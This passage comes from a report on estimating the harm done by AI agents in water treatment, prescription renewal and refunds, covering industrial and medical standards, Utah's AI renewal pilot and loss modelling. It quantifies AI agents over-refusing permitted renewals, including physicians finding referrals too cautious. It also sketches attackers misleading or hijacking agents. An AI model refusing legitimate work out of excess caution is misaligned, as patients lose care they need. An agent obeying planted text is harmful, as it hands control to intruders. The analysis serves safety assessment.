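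Others Labs interviewed want more restrictions. Mike Carr, of the security company Xona Systems, advises plants not to give AI tools direct access to production equipment, and to have a person approve any change AI recommends for critical infrastructure. Shahzad Khan, of the automation company Yokogawa, recommends isolating AI from the core control network, for example with devices that pass data in only one direction. A plant that did this would avoid most of the gap, but its agent could then only advise.

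ISA's official position is also more cautious than Reynolds' remark. The ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance's summary, *ISA's New Position Paper Offers Stance on Industrial AI*, calls the series a flexible and comprehensive foundation for securing AI, but also asks companies to consider risks specific to AI, such as poor data, manipulation by attackers and *model drift*, in which a model becomes less accurate as conditions change. In a guest article, the Alliance likewise tells organisations to add AI risks to the lists they use in risk assessments.

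A team following Part 3-2 can list an agent's mistakes as a threat. I think the gap is that IEC 62443 has no level that measures how well a zone withstands those mistakes, and no requirements based on such a level.

### Connected devices, cloud services and AI

IEC has begun to adapt the series to the *industrial internet of things*, meaning control equipment with constant network connections, often to cloud services. In December 2025 it published PAS 62443-1-6, *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2025), which explains how to apply the series to such equipment. IEC acknowledges that it wrote much of the series before this equipment was common. One device may now do jobs that used to belong to different zones, and one job may be spread across several devices and a cloud service. Owners therefore have to define zones by function as well as by physical location.

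The advice on outside services is the most useful for agents. When another company's computers perform a function for the plant, IEC advises the owner to authenticate that function and check that it works as expected. It also discusses continued checks, which matter for the waterworks agent because its supplier might update the model overnight. The specification adds the role of *cloud service provider*, which fits a company that hosts a language model, but the asset owner still decides what risk is acceptable.

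The specification also discusses *zero trust*, an approach that assumes attackers may already be inside the network and therefore checks every request for access. In one example, a device gets access only after the system has compared its behaviour with a normal baseline. Such a check might detect an agent that suddenly changes the dose 60 times an hour instead of four, but probably not a single wrong dose that looks normal. IEC says it isn't yet clear how zero trust applies to industrial automation, and the current series doesn't discuss it.

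None of the specification's headings mentions AI. IEC plans to use the specification in revising the series, and automatically withdraws documents of this type after four years. A draft European amendment to Part 4-2, listed as ELOT's *EN IEC 62443-4-2:2019/prAA:2026* (2026), would modify many requirements, including those on input validation and deterministic output. Another draft amendment, BSI's *BS EN IEC 62443-4-1:2018/AA Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2026), concerns secure product development. ISA has also published a technical report, TR62443-2-2, to help owners manage security measures in daily operation.

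As of December 2026, ISA and IEC do not appear to have published a part of the IEC 62443 series specifically about AI agents. The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners is more specific about AI, but it isn't part of the series and doesn't define security levels.

### What to add to each step

The team can follow Part 3-2 and add questions about the agent's own decisions at each step, so the plant doesn't need a separate process for its agent. The additions in this table are a proposal and don't come from the standard.

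| Step in Part 3-2 | What to add for an agent |
|---|---|
| Define the system under consideration | The whole configured system, including the model's version and the supplier's computers |
| Make an initial assessment | The worst result of any command the agent can give, even without an intruder |
| Divide the system into zones and conduits | Every source of text that can influence a command, including work orders and public forms |
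| Compare the initial risk with what the owner tolerates | A separate comparison for the agent's mistakes |
| Assess each zone and conduit in detail | Scenarios in which the agent errs or someone misleads it, how often they might happen, and which barriers still work when its credentials are valid |
| Set the SL-T | A separate limit on how often a dangerous command may reach the process |
| Document the requirements | Limits on values and rates of change, rules for approval, records of what the agent read, and changes that require a new assessment |
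| Obtain the asset owner's approval | Explicit acceptance of the remaining risk from mistakes as well as attacks |

The team needs to take particular care when comparing the initial risk with the tolerable risk, because Part 3-2 lets it skip the detailed assessment if the initial risk is low enough. If the waterworks runs the model on its own server, with no connection to the internet or the business network, the risk from intruders might be tolerable. A team that considered only attacks would then skip the detailed assessment, even though the agent could still misread a sensor or an operator's instruction.

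The separate limit on dangerous commands is just as important. Suppose, with invented numbers, that intruders would use the agent to order a dangerous dose from a pump once in 50 years, and the agent would order one by mistake once a year, for a total of 1.02 dangerous commands a year. A higher security level that stopped every intruder would cut the total by only 2%, to one a year. A mechanical stop on the pump that fails 1 time in 100 would instead allow about one dangerous dose in 98 years, whatever caused the commands.

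## How is patient harm estimated?

Makers of medical devices, from infusion pumps to diagnostic software, usually estimate harm with ISO 14971, an international standard for risk management. It defines a *hazard* as a potential source of harm, a *hazardous situation* as a circumstance that exposes people to a hazard, and *harm* as the resulting injury. For the medication agent, the hazard might be a blood thinner that a hospital has told a patient to stop taking. The hazardous situation arises when she takes the renewed drug home, and the harm is a bleed. Plant engineers often use "hazard" for a dangerous state of the system, which is closer to ISO 14971's hazardous situation, so a team that borrows from both fields should first agree on what the terms mean.

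An annex to the standard splits the probability of harm in two:

P(harm) = P1 × P2

P1 is the probability that the hazardous situation arises, and P2 is the probability that it then leads to harm. If a pharmacist cancels a wrong renewal, the patient never faces the hazard, so the pharmacist's check lowers P1. P2 accounts for the chance that a patient takes the drug but stays well. Srivastava's equation divides the probability earlier, at the agent's failure, so its factors shouldn't be mixed with P1 and P2. Separating P1 from P2 is useful because testers can estimate most of P1 by watching the agent and the pharmacy, but P2 requires evidence of what the drug does to people.

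ISO/TR 24971, the companion guide, gives an example of five severity classes. The right-hand column applies them to the medication agent.

| Class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Inconvenience or temporary discomfort | A second trip to the pharmacy |
| Minor | Temporary injury that needs no treatment | A rash that fades |
| Serious | Injury that needs medical treatment | A bleed that doctors stop in hospital |
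| Critical | Permanent impairment | Lasting kidney damage |
| Catastrophic | Death | A fatal bleed |

The same wrong renewal can end in any of these, so each class needs its own P2.

The standard doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable. The manufacturer has to set its criteria in advance, then reduce the risk through safer design first, protective measures second, and warnings or training last. If the residual risk still exceeds the criteria and further reduction isn't practicable, the manufacturer may try to show that the benefits outweigh it. Only benefits to health or patient care count, so the clinic's savings on staff can't offset the risk of a bleed.

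In 2023 the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation, a US standards body, published TIR34971, a guide to applying ISO 14971 to machine learning. It keeps the same process and adds causes of harm to look for, including training data that don't represent the patients, bias, users who trust the output too much, and systems that keep changing after release. It has no formula for their probability. Agents that call tools were rare when it was published, so a team would have to find the hazards of the tools by another method, such as the STPA used for the medication agent.

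### Assuming that the software fails

IEC 62304, the standard for developing medical device software, classifies software by the harm it could cause. Class A software can't cause injury, class B could cause minor injury, and class C could cause serious injury or death. The class determines how thoroughly developers must document and test their work. When choosing a class, developers must assume that the software will fail, with a probability of 1, but they may take account of what happens after the failure, including safeguards outside the software.

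The standard sets the probability of software failure at 1 because engineers have no agreed way to estimate it. A program with a coding fault fails every time it receives the input that triggers the fault, and nobody knows how often that will happen. An agent's mistakes on ordinary requests, however, are frequent and varied enough to count. If reviewers find 6 wrong renewals among 3,000 in shadow operation, the clinic has a measured error rate of 0.2% and may be tempted to use that in place of the 1.

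That's reasonable for estimating expected harm, but the rate covers only misjudgements on requests like those in the test. It doesn't cover a fault in the surrounding software that swaps two patients with the same name, or an update that changes the model overnight. Suppose 5% of requests should be refused, but an update makes the agent renew everything and staff take five working days to notice. At 80 requests a day, the agent would send 20 wrong renewals that week, half its usual number for a year.

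A measured failure rate doesn't lower the software's safety class, since under IEC 62304 the class is assigned on the assumption that the software fails. The medication agent would be in class C, because a wrong renewal can kill a patient and a pharmacist will miss some of the errors. The clinic therefore needs the measured rate to forecast ordinary harm and the assumption of failure to decide which barriers it can't do without.

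### The medication agent's estimate

All the numbers here are illustrative. The agent sends 20,000 renewals a year.

| Step | Share | Number a year |
|---|---|---|
| Renewals sent | – | 20,000 |
| Wrong renewals | 0.2% | 40 |
| Missed by the pharmacist | 10% of those | 4 |
| Serious harm to the patient | 5% of those | 0.2 |

P1 is 1 in 5,000 per renewal and P2 is 1 in 20, so one renewal in 100,000 causes serious harm. That is one serious harm every five years on average, with an 18% chance of at least one in a given year.

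Each number could be wrong, some by more than others. The 0.2% figure is based on only six errors, and its 95% upper bound is about 0.39%, which would nearly double the estimated harm.

The assumption that the pharmacist catches 90% of wrong renewals is less certain. A pharmacist can spot a dangerous combination of two drugs dispensed by the same pharmacy, but can't see that a hospital recently stopped one of them. Suppose 10 of the 40 wrong renewals are for drugs a hospital has stopped, and the pharmacist catches only one of those and 27 of the other 30. Twelve wrong renewals would then reach patients instead of four, and the expected number of serious harms would rise from 0.2 to 0.6 a year.

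The 5% is an average over very different drugs. If a tenth of the errors that reach patients involve blood thinners and similar drugs, with a 32% chance of serious harm, and the rest carry a 2% chance, the average is still 5%, but that tenth causes 64% of the serious harm. Taking those drugs off the agent's list would prevent more harm than halving its error rate, although physicians would have to handle the extra requests.

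### Refusals, and the errors people make

The table above leaves out patients who needed a drug and didn't get it. Suppose the agent also wrongly refuses 400 requests a year, 40 of those patients go without the drug long enough to be at risk, and 1% of those 40 are seriously harmed. That adds 0.4 serious harms a year, twice as many as the wrong renewals cause. A developer who looked only at wrong renewals could make the agent more cautious and believe it had become safer, even if wrong refusals were causing more harm than before.

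The clinic also has to compare the agent with what would happen without it. In the last row, physicians make somewhat more wrong renewals than the agent, and 100 patients a year go without a drug for too long while they wait for a physician.

| Who decides | Serious harms from wrong renewals | Serious harms from refusals and delays | Total a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
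| An agent with half the wrong renewals and twice the refusals | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Physicians | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.3 |

*The prevalence and nature of prescribing and monitoring errors in English general practice* (Avery and colleagues, 2013) reports a prescribing or monitoring error in about 1 in 20 of the roughly 6,000 prescription items reviewed, and a severe error in about 1 in 550. An agent's rate of 0.2% can't be fairly compared with the 1 in 20, because the English count included missing blood tests and incomplete instructions, and covered new prescriptions as well as renewals. A fair comparison would require sending the same requests to the agent and to physicians, and having reviewers grade the decisions without knowing who made them.

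### What studies of medical AI have measured

The most detailed evidence on harm concerns the advice AI systems give rather than the actions they take. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) examined what could happen if a doctor followed an AI system's advice exactly. They took 100 questions that primary care physicians had sent to specialists at Stanford and altered details to protect the patients' identities. Three physicians per case rated the harm of taking or omitting every plausible action, 4,249 in all. An error counted as severe only if all three agreed that it was.

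The mid-2026 results cover 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources. Their advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to order a critical test. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases.

These percentages can't be used in the medication agent's estimate. Wu and colleagues describe them as indicators for a selected set of cases, not rates of real events, and the cases were hard enough for a physician to ask a specialist. The benchmark has 1,100 items, but 1,000 of them are variants of the 100 cases, and results within a case were strongly correlated (0.5 to 0.85). The usual correction for this reduces the 1,100 items to the equivalent of roughly 115 to 185 independent cases. The pattern of errors does apply to the agent. A reviewer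 who checks only whether its renewals are right would miss the kidney test that it never asked for.

The same project ran a randomised study of 101 physicians, who each wrote plans for six cases, some with GPT-5.4 and some without AI. Their plans were better with AI but still scored below those of many AI systems working alone, often because the physicians left out good advice that the AI had given them. Part of this gap may be an artefact, because the scoring rewarded completeness and the automatic grader often counted an action as missing when the physician had only implied it. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that a physician and an agent together will catch whatever either would catch alone. When AI systems reviewed each other, combinations of models from different companies did better than one model reviewing itself, which supports using a different model for any automated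 check on the agent.

A clinic that wants thousands of test cases will probably have a language model score them, and those scores may be unreliable. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), which proposes a panel of such judges, cites a study in which different models showed almost no agreement on absolute scores (0.042, where 1 is perfect). The NOHARM grader, however, agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another (0.80 and 0.78 respectively, on a similar scale), probably because it only had to match an answer to a list of actions that experts had already rated. A clinic would benefit from writing such a list before it uses a model for grading.

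Some benchmarks test an agent's actions. *MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025) gave agents 300 tasks in a simulated health record system with 100 patients, such as finding a test result or ordering a drug. The best model completed about 70%. Those models are now old, and the score doesn't distinguish harmless failures from dangerous ones, so failing to find a blood test counts the same as ordering ten times the right dose.

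Few prospective studies follow real patients. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025), a study by OpenAI and the Kenyan clinic chain Penda Health, covered 39,849 visits. A language model read clinicians' notes and warned them of possible mistakes. Physicians who reviewed a sample of visits found that clinicians with the warnings made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without them. Patients in the two groups didn't differ significantly in how they felt afterwards. The clinician made every decision, so the study supports using AI to check clinicians' work but doesn't show how well clinicians would check an AI's decisions.

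### Figures that did not survive contact with a hospital

A developer's test results can overstate how well a model works in hospitals. A well-known example predates today's AI agents. Epic, a large supplier of health records software, sold hospitals a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic's documents reported an accuracy of 0.76 to 0.83, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) reported 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. At the alert threshold examined, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis, yet raised alerts for 18% of all patients.

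Epic replied that hospitals should tune the threshold before use. Tuning might have improved the balance between missed cases and false alarms, but the accuracy score doesn't depend on the threshold, so an untuned threshold can't explain the drop. The definition of sepsis was probably one cause, since Epic's figures relied partly on billing codes and on when doctors had begun treatment.

Hospitals can find such problems before any patient depends on the model by running it in shadow operation, which medical researchers call a *silent trial*. *The Silent Trial* (Kwong et al., 2022) describes one for a model that detects blocked kidneys in babies. The model's accuracy fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 in the trial, no better than chance. The team traced the drop to differences in the babies' ages, in which kidney was affected and in the image format. After they corrected for these, accuracy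 rose to between 0.85 and 0.91. A silent trial would be the natural way to measure the 0.2% for the medication agent, and the clinic would need to repeat it at each new site.

### Who requires what

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. England has two clinical safety standards for health IT, which apply whether or not the software counts as a medical device.

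| Document | Who uses it | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| FDA draft guidance on AI-enabled devices (January 2025) | Device makers | Evidence on the data, performance in different groups of patients, risks, and monitoring after release |
| FDA guidance on predetermined change control plans (final version December 2024, updated August 2025) | Device makers | A description of planned changes to the model and how the maker will test each one |
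| FDA guidance on clinical decision support (revised January 2026) | Makers of software that advises clinicians | Four conditions under which the software is not a device |
| DCB0129 | Makers of health IT for England | A hazard log and a safety case, under a clinician responsible for safety |
| DCB0160 | English organisations that deploy health IT | The same for the system as they have set it up |
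| IEC 81001-5-1 | Makers of health software | Secure development, including threat analysis and the handling of vulnerabilities |

FDA guidance isn't binding, and none of these documents sets an acceptable error rate for an agent that prescribes. A change control plan is the most relevant to an agent whose model keeps changing. If the FDA approves the plan along with the device, the maker can make the planned changes without a new application. A supplier's unannounced switch to another model would probably not fit such a plan.

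Many healthcare agents are outside US device law. It doesn't cover software that only books appointments, handles bills or stores records. Software is also exempt if it doesn't analyse medical images or signals, works from medical information, makes recommendations to a health professional, and lets that person check the reasons independently. The medication agent might meet all four conditions while it drafts renewals for a physician, but it would stop meeting them once it sent renewals by itself. Changing the agent's autonomy can therefore change its legal status, even if the software stays the same.

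An agent that falls outside device law can still harm patients. A booking agent, for example, could delay a cancer diagnosis by cancelling an urgent appointment. The English standards suit such agents better than device law does, because they require the hospital to assess the system as configured as well as the product it bought. However, their example risk matrix, with five levels of likelihood and five of severity, has the weaknesses that Cox described.

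IEC 81001-5-1 adapts the secure development part of IEC 62443 to health software. An intruder who takes over the medication agent could raise P1, the probability of a hazardous situation, for thousands of people at once. The evidence should therefore include the threat analysis the standard requires, although the standard doesn't estimate harm to patients.

In practice, the FDA has left oversight of the first prescribing agent to Utah. In January 2026, it declined to comment on the state's pilot and said the matter was outside its purview, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. In July, Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the agency had signalled it didn't plan to intervene.

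### Utah's renewal pilot

Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows Doctronic's AI to renew existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. The parties signed it in October 2025, although its title calls it a draft. The AI may not start a new drug, change a treatment or renew controlled substances. Patients prove their identity and photograph the label or bottle. The system compares this information with pharmacy records from the Surescripts network and asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs and new illnesses. It passes complex or contradictory cases to a physician, and patients and pharmacists can also ask for one.

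After reviewing the renewals of the first 1,250 patients, physicians will check only 5% to 10% of renewals each month. At the medication agent's invented error rate, a 5% sample of 20,000 renewals would contain about two of the 40 wrong ones. The agreement lists benchmarks, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no pass marks for them. Becker's Hospital Review describes the first stage as 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, but the agreement specifies 250 patients in total. Spread over 192 drugs, that many patients provide almost no evidence about any one drug.

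Results from the first five months appeared in May. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two physicians agreed with 97% of the recommendations. The AI referred the remaining 28% of cases to physicians, who considered 31% of these referrals too cautious. Out of 100 requests, about two were recommended for renewal without either physician's support, and about nine were referrals that physicians considered too cautious.

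Neither figure is a rate of harm. The 97% is biased upward because only the disagreements got a second opinion, which could raise the agreement but never lower it. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, although the state has begun an independent review. More seriously, Doctronic's physicians judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so an error caused by missing information could count as agreement.

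Before the launch, the company had told regulators that its AI matched physicians' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. The pilot's lower figure was for renewals, so it shows that the urgent-care result was a poor predictor of performance on renewals, but not that the AI got worse.

About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no reports of serious safety incidents. In the analyses Doctronic supplied, disagreements between its AI and physicians carried a minor-to-moderate risk at worst. Outside testers who attacked the system had found possible weaknesses, which the Office thought unlikely to harm typical users. The Office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit. The absence of reported incidents is also weak evidence of safety, because Doctronic has to report only the harm it becomes aware of, and a patient who bleeds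 may go to a hospital that doesn't know about the pilot.

### The objections and the state's replies

In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter calling for the pilot's immediate suspension and complaining that the board had learned of the agreement only afterwards. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports the board's argument that renewals require a fresh assessment of doses, side effects and interactions. Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, says in Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* that a patient who comes for a renewal may mention a headache or a rash, and a clinician has to work out whether the drug is the cause.

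The state refused to suspend the pilot. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials pointed out that a physician still approved every renewal and that the state could cancel the pilot at any time. This is a fair answer for the first phase, which was still running in August, but it doesn't settle the board's worry about whether the AI will be safe once a physician no longer approves every renewal.

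The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) addresses the harder objection, that the AI often lacks the patient's full health record. The Office concedes that pharmacy data can show a prescription as active after a hospital has stopped it, and that they don't contain test results or new diagnoses. These gaps matter most in long-term illness, which is all the pilot covers. But the Office argues that other ways of continuing a prescription are no better informed. Pharmacists in most states may issue emergency refills from dispensing records alone, and busy clinics often approve renewals with little review.

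That comparison is legitimate, since ISO 14971 also involves weighing benefits and the clinic's own estimate needed a human baseline. But Utah limits emergency refills to 30 days or the quantity last dispensed, and the Office acknowledges that a pharmacist may know the patient. The Office also cites an estimate that 125,000 people in the US die each year from not taking their medicines. This figure shows that refusals can be dangerous, but it doesn't show that the pilot saves lives, because nobody knows how many of those deaths faster renewals would prevent.

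The Office decided not to require the full record, because more than a fifth of Utah's adults have no primary care provider and might lose access. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free video appointment. One of its reasons was that the drug list already excluded medicines that need routine laboratory tests. But the same memorandum proposed requiring laboratory results for apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which affect clotting, and for the diuretic chlorthalidone. All four were on the list, so the list protected patients less than the Office had assumed.

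The memorandum also proposed removing flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, and asking patients about bleeding before each renewal of a blood thinner. It objected to Doctronic's terms of service, which denied liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater. By November the state had dropped two drugs from the list, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

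Later pilots reflect some of this criticism. August AI, the second company with permission to test renewals, plans to start with lower-risk drugs from a list of about 148. FOX 13 News' *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* reports that the state says its agreement includes clearer liability, better access to health records and outside evaluation. Unlike Doctronic's AI, Nolla Health's writes new prescriptions, but only for eight acne creams and gels. Physicians review the first 100 patients' prescriptions in advance and the next 400 patients' afterwards. If they found no errors among those 500 patients, the true error rate could still be 0.6%. That rate is easier to accept when an error is likely to cause dry skin than when it is likely to cause a bleed.

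## How is financial loss estimated?

Financial losses are easier to add up than injuries because they are all measured in money, but one large loss can outweigh hundreds of small ones. The refund agent's expected loss of $20,000 a year helps the wholesaler set a budget. To judge whether a bad year could bankrupt the company, the wholesaler also needs to estimate the *tail loss*, the loss in rare, extreme outcomes.

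### From single losses to a yearly total

Banks have long used the *loss distribution approach* to estimate losses from fraud, mistakes and system faults. The analyst chooses a *frequency distribution*, which gives the probability of each possible number of losses in a year, and a *severity distribution*, which gives the probability that a loss exceeds any given size. A computer simulates a year by drawing the number of losses from the first distribution, drawing the size of each loss from the second, and adding up the sizes. After a million simulated years, the analyst can estimate the average annual total and the total that only one year in 1,000 exceeds.

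The refund agent causes an average of one loss a year, and the mean loss is $20,000. Suppose the sizes of the losses follow a *lognormal* distribution, meaning their logarithms follow a bell curve, and the standard deviation of those logarithms (sigma) is 2, which is also an invented value. The median loss is then $20,000 divided by e^(sigma²/2), or about $2,700. Only 3.6% of losses exceed $100,000, but they account for 58% of the money lost.

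In the worst years, a single huge loss usually makes up almost the whole total, so the analyst can estimate the tail without a simulation. With one loss a year, the total exceeded once in 1,000 years is close to the size that one loss in 1,000 exceeds. On a bell curve, that point is 3.09 standard deviations above the middle:

1-in-1,000-year loss ≈ $2,707 × e^(3.09 × 2) ≈ $1.3 million

The once-in-1,000-years loss of $1.3 million is about 65 times the mean loss. The *single-loss approximation* used here ignores the year's other losses, but they add only about $20,000 on average. "Once in 1,000 years" means a 0.1% chance every year, including the agent's first. In years when the loss exceeds $1.3 million, it averages about $2.8 million.

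If the agent caused ten losses a year instead of one, its expected loss would be ten times as large, but the 1-in-1,000-year loss would rise only to about $4.6 million. Sigma affects the tail much more than the number of losses does, and it is harder to estimate.

### What ten losses can show

At one loss a year, the wholesaler would need about ten years to record ten losses. There is a 70% chance that none of them would exceed $100,000. The wholesaler would then estimate a mean loss of about $8,800, less than half the true figure, and would have no record of the large losses that matter most.

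The table shows how much depends on sigma if the median stays at $2,707.

| Sigma | Mean loss | 1-in-1,000-year loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | $8,300 | $280,000 |
| 2 | $20,000 | $1.3 million |
| 2.5 | $62,000 | $6.1 million |

Ten losses are too few to distinguish these cases. If the logarithms of the ten losses have a standard deviation of 2, the 95% confidence interval for the true sigma runs from about 1.4 to 3.7. The 1-in-1,000-year loss could then be anywhere from $190,000 to more than $200 million. This range also assumes that losses follow a lognormal curve. Other curves may fit ten small losses equally well but give very different estimates of rare, large losses. In 2017 the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, decided to stop letting banks use their own models of this kind to set capital, partly because modelling practices differed too much to compare the results.

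Analysts therefore add *scenario analysis*, describing a specific bad event and working out its cost step by step. Suppose a fraudster takes control of the refund agent, which can pay up to $50,000 once a minute. If staff notice after an hour and recover half the money, the wholesaler loses $1.5 million. If they take eight hours to notice, it loses $12 million. A limit of $200,000 a day on total refunds would reduce both losses to $100,000. Analysts can calculate these losses without a severity curve because the figures come from the agent's permissions and the staff's response time.

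People still have to judge how often such an event would happen. Suppose the wholesaler's fraud experts expect a loss above $500,000 once in 50 years, while the curve implies once in about 220. Fitting the curve to their estimate raises sigma to about 2.5 and the 1-in-1,000-year loss fivefold, to about $7 million. Because one opinion can change the result this much, it is worth asking several experts separately and recording their reasons. The experts could also look at losses at other companies, although those that become public tend to be unusually large.

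### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, the US broker Knight Capital lost a large amount of money through an automated system that executed its code as written. The fullest account is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight consented to the order without admitting or denying its findings.

Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the markets. Its servers still contained an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function had used a counter to detect when it had filled an order, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest the function. In July 2012 a technician installed new software on only seven of the router's eight servers. The new software reused a flag that had once activated the old function.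 On 1 August, orders with this flag reached the eighth server and activated the old function, which kept sending orders to the market long after it had filled the customers' orders.

In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion in shares it didn't want and had sold another $3.15 billion in shares it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million, slightly above the $440 million that Srivastava and Sah used in their calculation.

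Before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. Senior employees saw a large position building up when trading began, but their monitoring tool didn't show the limits and couldn't stop orders. In one attempt to fix the problem, staff removed the new software from the seven working servers, which activated the old function there too.

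Knight needed a limit on its total position, because a cap on the size of each order would hardly have helped when the average trade was only about 100 shares. It had a $2 million limit on the account where the unexplained trades collected, but it hadn't connected this limit to the system that sent orders. At the day's average pace, the position grew by about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic limit would have stopped the orders almost at once. If Knight had then lost the same 7% of the position's value, the loss would have been about $140,000. This is a rough estimate, because the account also held other positions and orders already on their way could have taken it over the limit. A check that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it could also have caught the error.

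Knight's loss history would have been a poor guide to how much it could lose. In October 2011, it lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk mistakenly used test data to quote prices. Ten months later, it lost about 60 times as much. The SEC found that Knight had fixed the particular problem behind the first loss without asking more broadly whether it could prevent erroneous orders. Its compliance review mainly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, and didn't cover what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The assessor of an AI agent could easily make the same mistake by testing each barrier on the list without asking which barriers are missing.

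### Rules for trading systems

Knight had broken the SEC's market access rule. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million settlement, its first enforcement action under the rule. The rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires brokers with market access to have controls that reject orders above preset credit or capital thresholds. The controls must also reject orders whose price or size is unreasonable, individually or over a short period, and orders that look like duplicates. The broker must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them.

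The financial controls must be under the broker's direct and exclusive control, so neither a hedge fund that trades through the broker nor the fund's AI agent can take over those limits. The broker largely decides how high to set the thresholds. SEC staff have said only that setting them takes "reasonable business judgment", according to a legal summary published by Mondaq. A broker could therefore comply with a threshold high enough to allow a ruinous loss, so it needs its own estimate of rare, extreme losses.

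The EU has similar rules for firms that use trading algorithms, in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6. Firms must have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel all their unexecuted orders. It can't reverse completed trades, so RTS 6 also calls for controls before an order reaches the market, real-time alerts, and further checks after the trade. Other articles cover controlled deployment, stress tests, material changes and a yearly self-assessment. The UK kept these rules when it left the EU. Under the version published by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, *Resilience of Trading Systems* (2017), a firm must establish how it will develop and test an algorithm before deploying or substantially updating it. Replacing the language model inside a trading agent would probably count as a substantial update.

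RTS 6 doesn't mention AI, but a supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading, published in February by the EU's markets regulator, ESMA (2026), touches on it. The law firm Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence* explains that ESMA expects firms to consider AI's influence on their algorithms in the yearly self-assessment, although the briefing isn't binding. In the United States, the brokers' self-regulatory body FINRA has suggested that autonomous agents may need new kinds of oversight, such as tracking their actions and restricting their access to systems, according to Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2025).

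None of these trading rules covers the wholesaler's refund agent, but the wholesaler can still copy their most useful requirement, an automatic limit on the total the agent pays out in an hour or a day.

### Model risk management

Banks also use models for purposes other than trading, such as predicting whether a borrower will repay. *Model risk management* is the practice of controlling the losses that wrong or misused models can cause. A bank keeps an inventory of its models, has someone other than the developer check each one, and compares the models' predictions with what happens. Bank supervisors call this kind of checking *effective challenge* when the people doing it have enough expertise, independence and influence to get a model changed.

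For 15 years, the main US guidance on model risk management was a Federal Reserve letter known as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced it on 17 April 2026, so a bank whose policy for AI agents still relies on SR 11-7 is using withdrawn guidance. The two other federal banking regulators issued the same revised guidance, which the OCC published as *Model Risk Management* (2026).

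The new guidance doesn't fill the gap. Its third footnote describes generative and agentic AI models as novel and rapidly evolving, and states that they "are not within the scope of this guidance". The guidance does cover older kinds of AI, so if a bank's refund agent checks a conventional fraud score before paying, the guidance applies to the score but not to the agent.

Banks still have obligations for agents. The same footnote says a bank's own risk management and governance practices should determine the controls for tools outside the guidance. The guidance isn't enforceable even for the models it covers, but the Federal Reserve warns that supervisors may act on violations of law and on unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor model risk management. The law firm Davis Polk reports that the regulators promised to request information on banks' use of AI, including agents, "in the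 near future". Meanwhile, American Banker complains in *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* that bankers have to work out much of this for themselves.

Much of the guidance would suit agents anyway. For example, it advises banks to assess risk across all their models together, because several may depend on the same data or assumptions, and to validate a supplier's model even if the supplier keeps the code secret. Comparing results with reality is harder for an agent, because nobody may ever discover that a refund it gave was undeserved, whereas a wrong credit score eventually shows up as a default.

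Supervisors elsewhere have scoped their guidance differently. In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk management that would apply to all financial institutions and explicitly cover AI agents. The UK Prudential Regulation Authority's model risk principles have applied since May 2024 to banks that use their own models to calculate capital. Their definition of a model includes systems with qualitative outputs, so it could cover a language model.

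### Scoring agents by impact and autonomy

Without official guidance on agents, researchers have proposed their own methods. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, give each agent an impact score I from 1 to 10 and an autonomy score A from 1 to 5. They add a score T for its tools, in which an irreversible tool such as a wire transfer counts ten times as much as one that only reads internal data. T can't exceed 20. The total is:

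R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T

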